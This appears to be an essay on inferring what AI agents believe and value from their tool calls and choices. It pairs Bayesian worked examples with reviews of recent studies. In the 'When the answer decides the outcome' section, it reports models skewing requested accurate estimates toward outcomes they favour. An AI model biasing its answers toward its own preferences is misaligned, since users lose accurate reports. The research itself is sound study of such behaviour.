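An analyst can't separate an agent's beliefs from its utilities using a single choice, and asking the agent for its beliefs works only if it acts on the beliefs it reports. The analyst can instead observe a series of tool calls and their results. Each result is evidence about a tool's reliability, so it should change the agent's beliefs about that tool but not its values. An agent that drops a tool after it fails and returns to it after it succeeds is tracking reliability. An agent that keeps using a tool through repeated failures may badly want what the tool delivers, have a firm prior belief that it is reliable, or tend to repeat its actions.

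### Three failures in a row

Suppose that the agent in the running example trusts A as if it had already seen nine successes and one failure. Statisticians write this prior as Beta(9, 1). After s more successes and f more failures, the believed reliability is

p_A = (9 + s) / (10 + s + f)

Three failures lower the agent's estimate of A's reliability from 0.90 to 9/13, or 0.69. The agent still values X at 1 and Y at 1.2, and it has learned nothing new about B. Calling A is now worth 0.69 to the agent, compared with 0.72 for B. At β = 10, the probability that the agent picks A falls from 86% to 73% after one failure, 57% after two and 43% after three.

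This shows that the agent learns, but not yet what it values. The table shows the three earlier agents that all picked A 86% of the time for different reasons. Each agent's trust in A is assumed to count as much as evidence from ten runs.

| Initial trust in A | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Picks of A after three failures | Picks of A after three successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.2 | 43% | 88% |
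| 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 43% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.44 | 43% | 98% |

Three failures multiply each agent's trust by 10/13, so the value of a call, which is the product of trust and utility, falls equally for all three. Three successes have a bigger effect on an agent that trusted the tool less. Trust rises from 0.9 to 0.92, from 0.75 to 0.81 and from 0.5 to 0.62, and the value of a call rises by 0.02, 0.07 and 0.21 respectively. The analyst can therefore use failures to estimate how firm the prior is, and then successes to estimate the utility of X. Doing the same with B gives the utility of Y, and β cancels from the ratio of the two utilities.

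Telling 88% from 92% would take several hundred runs. The method also depends on the agent learning in exactly this way. If the agent takes a failure as a sign of a current fault, which Nakayashiki argues can be reasonable, it will abandon A sooner, and the analyst will wrongly infer that its prior was weak. An agent that has switched to B also stops learning about A. It may call A again only to check whether it is working, so the analyst needs a model of how far ahead the agent plans.

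### Why an agent might stay

Each row below changes one thing about the agent in the running example. A repetition bias of 2 adds 2 to the log odds that the agent calls the same tool again.

| | Picks of A at the start | After three failures | Failures needed before it favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86% | 43% | 3 |
| X is worth 1.5 | over 99% | 96% | 9 |
| Prior worth 100 runs | 86% | 82% | 26 |
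| Repetition bias of 2 | 86% | 85% | 8 |

The agent that values X at 1.5 is easy to identify before anything fails, because it almost never picks B. The firm prior and the repetition bias are much harder to tell apart.

Suppose the analyst runs ten fresh conversations in which A fails three times, and the agent then picks A in eight of them. If the analyst initially considers the unchanged agent, the firm prior and the repetition bias equally likely, Bayes' rule gives them probabilities of 3%, 50% and 47%. The data almost rule out the unchanged agent but barely distinguish between the other two. If the analyst had initially considered repetition four times as likely as each of the alternatives, the result would be 78% for repetition and 21% for the firm prior, a difference due almost entirely to that initial assumption.

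A different experiment would help more than more runs of this one. The analyst could show the agent a log of the same three failures at the start of a new conversation, when it has no previous call to repeat. Assuming the agent gives the log as much weight as its own experience, it should pick A 82% of the time if it has a firm prior and 43% of the time if it has a repetition bias.

### Inferring everything at once

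This calculation is a small case of joint Bayesian inference. The analyst describes a range of possible agents, each with its own beliefs, utilities and way of choosing, and gives each a prior probability. A model of planning then says how likely each agent would be to take the observed actions. The posterior probability of an agent, given those actions, is

P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) · P(agent)

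where ∝ means "is proportional to". Inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour is known as inverse reinforcement learning, and many such methods assume that the agent knows the facts and chooses well apart from random noise. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. A method that assumed the walker knew this would conclude that they wanted a walk.

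*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models agents that can have false beliefs and can give in to temptation because they value immediate rewards disproportionately. Such an agent takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. The agents walk around a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store.

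In one example, the walker skips the nearer donut store and eats at the farther one. It may not know that the nearer store is open, or it may like the farther one better. It may also have set out for the cafe and given in to temptation when it passed the donuts. The path fits all three explanations, so the method estimates how plausible each one is instead of choosing one.

In another example, the walker takes a long route to the cafe, past a noodle shop that is closed. It may be avoiding the donuts, or it may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. An analyst who looked only at where it ate would miss the second possibility. The detour is good evidence that the walker likes noodles if it was confident that the shop was open. If it never thought the shop was open, its liking for noodles doesn't affect its path, so the analyst's estimate of that liking stays at the prior.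 Similarly, an agent that tries a broken translation tool before turning to another probably wanted a translation and expected the first tool to work.

Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against human judgement. They asked 31 people to explain the donut walk and 40 to explain the cafe walk, then sorted the answers into categories. In both cases the method's three leading explanations matched people's, and false beliefs and plain preferences scored higher than temptation.

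In another example, a walker chose donuts on two of three walks and the cafe on the third. The method gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, because giving in to temptation explained the donuts. Without temptation in the model, it inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. Of 50 people, 54% thought that the walker preferred the cafe, but with a margin of error of 7 points, that is compatible with an even split. Agreement with people shows that the method's explanations seem natural to them, but not that its inferences are correct, since the walkers were invented and had no real preferences to check against.

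### Language models in repeated games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and decision habits together for Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games with a scripted partner, for one to five rounds. Players contribute to a shared pot in the public goods game, contribute to avoid a possible loss in the collective-risk game, and draw on a stock that can run out in the common-pool game. In every round, the model chose a number from 0 to 10.

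The utility function has weights for money, the environment and the gap between the players' earnings. An altruism share divides the weight on money between the model and its partner. Five other parameters describe how the model turns these values into choices.

| Parameter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Decision precision (β) | How closely choices follow the calculated values |
| Discount factor (δ) | How much weight later rounds get |
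| One-step planning (ω) | How often the model considers only the current round |
| Repetition bias (b) | A pull towards the previous action, or away from it if negative |
| Lapse rate (ε) | How often the model picks at random |

The probability of an action is

P = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · P_full + ω · P_one] + ε / 11

where P_full comes from planning to the end of the game and P_one from considering only the current round. Both include the repetition bias and the precision parameter. Lapses differ from low precision because they don't become rarer as the stakes rise. An agent choosing between two tools with a lapse rate of 10% would call the worse one at least 5% of the time, however bad it was.

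A small contribution might mean that the model puts little weight on its partner's interests, or that it doesn't plan ahead. Abels and colleagues fitted all the parameters together, so uncertainty about the decision habits carries over into the estimated preferences. Their priors favour full planning and few lapses, so when a preference and a lapse explain a choice about equally well, the estimate will tend to attribute the choice to the preference.

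The experiment that comes closest to testing whether the method recovers known preferences gave the models personas that described in words what to care about. Each of the 23 combinations of preferences corresponded to a set of target weights. The estimates correlated with the targets at 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool game.

Extreme personas were easy to tell apart. The average estimate was 0.05 for personas with an altruism share of 0 and 0.93 for those with a share of 1. But personas with target weights on money of 1/3 and 1/2 had almost the same estimates, 0.47 and 0.48. A persona that cared only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. The targets describe what the models were told to value, so we can't tell whether the method's estimates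 were wrong or the models didn't follow the instruction. Simulated players with known weights and known decision habits would give a cleaner test.

Without a persona, the models' estimated altruism was close to zero in all three games. In separate one-off choices, such as dividing tokens with a passive recipient, they weighted their own and the other party's money about equally. The gap remained in the final round of the games, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain it. Utilities estimated from one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another, even if the analyst models decision habits well.

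This study also doesn't infer the model's beliefs, the unknown that matters most for tools. The prompt disclosed the partner's rule, and the analysis assumed that the model believed it, much as the tool experiment assumes that the agent fully believes a stated reliability. Abels and colleagues warn that with unknown partners, the effects of a model's mistaken expectations could be attributed to its preferences. They also say that fitting everything together doesn't show that there is only one way to separate preferences from decision-making.

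### Beliefs, values and moves in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes beliefs but estimates them separately. In its experiment, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigated a text map of 9 by 9 squares, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Over 200 attempts it made 3,194 decisions, each a move up, down, left or right.

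They trained classifiers called probes on the model's internal activations to estimate what it believed about its position, the key and the door. They estimated what it valued by looking for the values of the neighbouring squares that best explained its moves. The belief–action gap is how much lower a move's expected value is than the best move's, given those estimated beliefs and values. In the running example, an agent that calls B has a gap of 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18.

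The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned. However, the beliefs that the probes recovered became less precise. On states outside the training set, the probes identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. So reasoning made the moves fit the estimated beliefs and values better, but apparently not because the model had a clearer idea of where it was.

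The estimated values are weak evidence, though. On new states they predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. A large gap may therefore mean that the values are wrong, not that the model acted against them. The inputs to the value estimate were probably not the main problem, because in a separate experiment on a four-room map, replacing the model's moves with those of a shortest-path planner raised accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. The model's moves seem too inconsistent, or too dependent on longer plans, for a value on each neighbouring square to explain them.

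Other results suggest that a model can have the right information and still choose badly. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Three cases are only an illustration, but a larger analysis suggests the same thing. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at intervals to see which move it favoured and what it reported about the map. The favoured move changed 682 times, but at least one of six reports changed between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases.

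They also added a sentence to the model's reasoning asserting that its second choice was correct. This always switched the model's choice when it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and did so in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time. The added sentence contained no new fact about the map, so its effect seems closer to that of assertive wording in a tool's listing than to learning. A tool study that allowed only for beliefs and utilities would have to attribute such a switch to one of them.

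### If the planning model is wrong

Steinhardt and Evans show how a wrong assumption about how someone makes decisions can lead to a confident mistake about what they value. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a method that assumes she plans well apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, since a good planner who cared would have written it at once. When she finally does the work, the method attributes her whole record to noise and returns to roughly its initial estimate. A method that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

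The same can happen with tools. The agent with a repetition bias of 2 picks A 85% of the time after three failures. An analyst who knew its prior, its β and the utility of Y, but left out the bias, would estimate the utility of X from those picks at 1.29, when the true value is 1. The analyst would conclude that the agent prefers X when it actually prefers Y, and seeing more picks after three failures would make the analyst more confident in that conclusion.

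A more realistic planning model may not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive how far behaviour can depart from the standard choice models before the inferred utilities become faulty. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred utilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that no realistic model of behaviour will be free of error. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

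A defender of joint inference can reply that rival models make different predictions, so an analyst can fit them to some of the actions and test them on the rest. The analyst who left out the repetition bias would predict that the agent picks A 99% of the time in a new conversation. The agent actually picks A 86% of the time, which would expose the mistake. Abels and colleagues compared models this way on game scenarios held out of the fitting. Their full model predicted choices better than one that fixed the preferences at the persona's targets and fitted only the decision habits. It also did better on most measures than one that fitted the preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning. A model fitted to one game and applied to another without refitting usually predicted the chosen action at least as well as perfect planning with the target preferences did.

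Steinhardt and Evans argue against relying on average accuracy. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that says the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that understands the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would make it score worse. They note that in language modelling, models that treated a sentence as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on grammatical structure.

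They suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the utilities. In a tool experiment, these are the choices that the rival explanations predict differently. If their priors are equally firm, the three agents that picked A 86% of the time also make identical choices after any number of failures by A, so testing more choices that follow failures could never tell them apart. The test set would have to include choices that follow successes.

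## How can recovered utilities be checked?

A formula can match every choice in an experiment and still describe nothing beyond it. If a recovered utility measures what the agent values, it should also predict choices at untested reliability levels and still hold when other tools deliver the same outcomes. It should agree with the agent's direct choices between those outcomes, and it should affect what the agent does when something is at stake.

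### New reliability levels

The crossed design used stated rates of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. For the agent in the running example, the fitted slopes were 10 for A and 12 for B. The experimenter can use these slopes to predict the agent's choices in a new case, where the stated rates are 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B. The log odds of choosing A are 7.5 − 6 = 1.5, so the agent should pick A 82% of the time. If it picks A in about 16 of 20 new conversations, the estimate passes the check.

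A second agent classes every rate as poor, fair or good, treating rates below 0.5 as 0.3, rates from 0.5 to 0.8 as 0.6, and higher rates as 0.9. In the nine original cells it chooses exactly like the first agent, so the logit model fits it perfectly. But in the new case it treats both tools as fair and picks A only 23% of the time, or in about 5 of 20 conversations.

The experimenter can still conclude that this agent prefers Y, because it favours Y whenever the two rates are equal. But the agent's choices don't fit a ratio of 1.2. With B at 0.5, the agent switches to A just above 0.8, which suggests that Y is worth 1.6 times as much as X. With B at 0.8, it switches at the same point, which suggests that X and Y are worth the same.

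Cases near the break-even point are the most informative, as they are when fitting the model. A rate outside the original range, such as 0.99, is also worth testing, since the agent may treat near-certainty differently.

### The same outcomes from other tools

The experimenter can test whether the utilities belong to the outcomes by introducing two new tools with invented names. C delivers the full text, Y, and D delivers the abstract, X. If both work 90% of the time, the log odds of picking C should be 10.8 − 9 = 1.8, so an agent passes if it picks C in about 86% of new conversations.

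An agent would fail this check if it valued X and Y equally, at 1.2, and fully accepted B's stated rate but gave A's only five sixths of the weight. Its slopes would be 10 for A and 12 for B, so an analyst who had seen only the original arrangement would conclude that Y is worth 1.2 times as much as X. That estimate would also correctly predict the agent's choices between A and B at any new reliability level. But if the agent fully accepts the stated rates for C and D, it picks each half the time.

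Swapping the outcomes between A and B would also have exposed this agent. Testing with new tools is a stronger check, because A and B may share a feature, such as being archives, that affects the agent's choices in both arrangements. But if C is another language model that writes out papers from memory, the agent may value its full texts less because they could contain invented passages. The prediction would then fail even though the agent likes genuine full texts as much as before. Before rejecting an estimate on this test, the experimenter should therefore check that the new tools deliver the same outcomes.

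### Direct choices and prices

The experimenter can also take the tools away and offer the agent a choice between X and Y, each for certain. With β = 10 and a difference in utility of 0.2, the agent should choose Y 88% of the time. β may be different for this simpler choice, so the main thing to check is whether the agent usually chooses Y. If it usually chooses X, either the recovered utilities are wrong or the agent values the outcomes differently when no tool is involved.

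Asking an agent to price its options can give a different ranking from asking it to choose between them. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 considered 28 pairs of gambles, where one gamble offered a smaller prize with a higher chance of winning than the other. In separate conversations, the models chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each. They often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, a reversal that psychologists had found in people in the 1970s.

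A randomly drawn choice disagreed with randomly drawn prices 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. In most of these disagreements, the safer gamble was chosen but the riskier one was priced higher. This happened in 38.9% of all comparisons at the lowest settings and 25.4% at the highest.

Some disagreement would arise even if choices and prices reflected the same preferences, because the answers vary. If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time and prices it higher 70% of the time, its choices and prices will disagree in 38% of cases when the answers are paired at random. The least disagreement that any pairing could produce is 10%, the difference between the two percentages. In the experiment, this minimum was 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest, so noise can't explain most of the reversal. But many of the pairs of gambles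 had nearly equal expected values, so even a small shift between the two questions is enough to reverse their order.

Tool choice often involves the same trade-off. The agent in the running example usually picks A, which it trusts at 0.9, over B, which it trusts at 0.6, but it might be willing to pay 10 cents for a call to B and only 8 cents for a call to A. If its prices were proportional to expected value, Y would be worth (10 / 0.6) / (8 / 0.9), or about 1.9 times as much as X, whereas its choices imply that Y is worth 1.2 times as much.

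The gambles came with stated odds, so different beliefs about the odds are an unlikely explanation. The models may have given the odds more weight when choosing and the size of the prize more weight when naming a price. In that case the utilities could be the same for both questions, but an analyst who assumed equal weighting would recover two different sets. A developer who wants to predict which tool an agent will call should therefore estimate utilities from choices. Prices are probably the better source for an agent that sets its own budget for each call.

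### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They had seven models choose between two outcomes at a time in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Some of these choices must have been easy to predict, since the options included saving one member of a group and saving many. But accuracy was 92.1% for policies, where the options don't differ in the number of lives saved.

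The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome was attached to which.

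The researchers also tested whether other changes to the prompt affected quality. The table shows how often work written under the first condition won, excluding ties.

| Conditions compared | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Urged to make an effort, or not | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Called "world-class", or only "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Preferred outcome, or dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
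| Harmful outcome, or none mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Urging the models to make an effort clearly improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while offering a preferred outcome clearly improved it in none. The models weren't already doing their best with the ordinary prompt, since the effort instruction easily beat it, but offering preferred outcomes didn't improve on that prompt either. Letting the models reason before writing their essays also made no difference.

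Expected utility gives one reason an incentive might have little effect. Extra effort is worth the increase in the chance of winning, times the chance that the sponsor delivers the prize, times the prize's utility. Suppose prize X has utility 1 and prize Y has utility 1.2. A model thinks trying harder would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and there is a 50% chance that the sponsor is real and will deliver. Extra effort is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 for X and 0.06 for Y, a difference of 0.01. When a tool delivers either outcome 90% of the time, their expected utilities differ by 0.18. A preference that strongly affects tool choice could therefore have almost no effect on effort.

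A larger difference in utility should make up for this, but Zhou and Ackerman found that larger gaps between the paired outcomes did not reliably lead to more wins, though the gaps ranged from 0.31 to 4.23 on the fitted scale. A model that was sure the sponsor didn't exist would ignore even the largest gap. The harmful outcomes are some evidence against that explanation, because they made the work worse even though they came from the same kind of imaginary sponsor. But they may have done so by triggering a trained reluctance to help with anything harmful, which wouldn't require the model to believe that the sponsor would pay.

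### What a weak effect means for tool choice

If preferred outcomes don't make models work harder, fitted utilities could still predict which tool an agent calls, because picking a tool is much more like the pairwise comparisons used to fit the utilities than like writing an essay. But we shouldn't then assume that an agent that prefers full texts will write better search queries for them or look for a way around an obstacle.

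A weak effect would also make the tool experiment easier to interpret, because beliefs are easier to separate from utilities if an agent uses every tool equally well. If an agent tried harder with tools whose outcomes it liked, those tools would work more often for it, and it could reasonably expect them to. Changing B's outcome from X to Y might then raise the agent's believed reliability for B from 0.6 to 0.7. The value of calling B would rise from 0.60 to 0.84 instead of 0.72, and an analyst who assumed that the reliability was still 0.6 would estimate the utility of Y as 1.4 instead of 1.2.

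### When the answer decides the outcome

Outcomes have a much larger effect when the model can bring them about directly. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked models for accurate estimates of obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side to a bad one. The threshold was the model's median estimate when no donation was mentioned, so an unbiased model would land on the good side about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time.

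Here a model doesn't have to estimate whether extra effort would win a competition, because any number past the threshold settles the bet. This may be why the effect was much larger than in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, although the outcome still depended on the user keeping the promise. However, Betley and colleagues didn't fit utilities for these causes beforehand. The bias was also about as large when the only consequence was that the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked, so it may have little to do with how much a model values good causes.

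Another of their experiments compares stated preferences with actions more directly. Models rated 100 leisure activities and, in other conversations, picked between two of them for a group of friends who had asked for a random choice. GPT-5.5's picks at its highest reasoning setting correlated with its ratings at 0.82. Naming an activity can't fail, so beliefs about success can't plausibly explain this correlation, but beliefs about what is good for the friends might. The correlation was 0.49 after the researchers controlled for the model's ratings of how much each activity would benefit the user. For Claude Opus 4.8, those benefit ratings explained the picks better than its own preferences did. When the models could call a coin-flipping tool, the correlation between their picks and their preferences largely disappeared.

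### Doing the chosen task

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. At the same output length, most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors.

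This could be a dislike of tedium, but the tedious tasks also had right and wrong answers, while the creative ones did not. A model that expects to convert each temperature correctly 99% of the time should expect a 45% chance of getting all 80 right and a 20% chance of getting all 160 right. If it wants a perfect list, it should choose the shorter task even if it doesn't mind tedium. But more capable models presumably make fewer such mistakes, and the difference between tedious and creative tasks still tended to grow with capability. Beliefs about errors would explain this only if stronger models were also much better at foreseeing their own errors.

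The models also chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them preferred questions designed to draw out the kind of reflective essay that models write when they can write about anything. If an honest answer would be unwelcome, the odds of choosing a question fell by a factor of about six, other features being equal. But a model may expect to do well at the kind of essay it writes spontaneously, and it may count an unwelcome answer as a failure because it expects the user to be dissatisfied.

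In a third experiment, models chose between professional tasks and began work on them. They preferred professional, scientific and technical work to real estate. Skill may be part of the reason, since models with higher coding scores preferred software tasks more strongly (a correlation of 0.47). But among the 15 models with a score on a test of graduate-level science, the correlation between that score and the preference for software tasks was 0.68. If models simply chose the work they were best at, coding scores should have predicted this preference better than science scores did.

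Wang and colleagues didn't ask the models how well they expected to do, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of each preference comes from expected success. It would help to ask for that estimate before each choice and to check whether the models do better at the tasks they prefer.

For tool choice, these results are better evidence about the cost of a call than about the utility of its outcome. If an agent dislikes repetitive work, a tool that makes it fill in 160 fields has a higher c_k, even if the agent is certain that the call will work and badly wants the result. This is consistent with Zhou and Ackerman's finding, because a model could prefer some kinds of work to others without working harder for a prize.

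### Trying a broken tool again

The strongest evidence that preferences affect tool use after the first call comes from an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues. They told three models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient, using a payment tool that always returned an error. They counted how many times each model tried before giving up, excluding runs in which it refused. In separate conversations, the models rated how much they would like a donation to each recipient.

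Models tried harder for recipients they liked. The correlation between liking and the average number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude and Gemini tried hardest when they could choose the recipient themselves. They tried less hard when the researchers assigned them the same recipients, so their effort can't have depended only on the outcome.

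All payments went through the same tool, so a model's general trust in that tool can't explain why it tried harder to pay some recipients than others. But its expectations could differ by recipient. It might take an error on a payment to a political party as a sign that the payment is blocked, and an error on a payment to a charity as a temporary fault.

A small difference in belief can have the same effect on behavior as a difference in preference. Consider an agent that tries again as long as the expected value of the next attempt exceeds its cost of 0.3. It initially gives the tool a 0.9 chance of working, and this estimate has the weight of ten runs of evidence. If the agent values the payment for success at 1, it gives up after 20 straight failures, when its estimate has fallen to 9/30, or 0.3. If it values the payment at 1.2, it gives up after 26. An agent that values the payment at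 1 would also give up after 26 failures if its initial estimate had the weight of 13 runs instead of ten.

After each error, the experimenter could ask the agent how likely the next attempt is to work. If the answers are the same for every recipient and the agent still tries longer for those it likes, a preference becomes the better explanation. The experimenter could also write error messages stating that the fault affects all payments equally.

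Betley and colleagues did compare beliefs with choices in a different experiment. They gave models sets of four answers to the same question and had them pick the best. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but labels randomly attributed them to four different models. On everyday questions, Claude Opus 4.7 picked answers labelled as Claude 3 Opus more often than answers labelled as GPT-4o. But when asked separately how well each model would do on such questions, it rated GPT-4o higher. Its stated beliefs would have led it to favour the GPT-4o label, so they can't explain its picks. However, it gave those ratings with reasoning turned off and picked the answers with reasoning turned on, so it may have viewed the two models differently when it chose.
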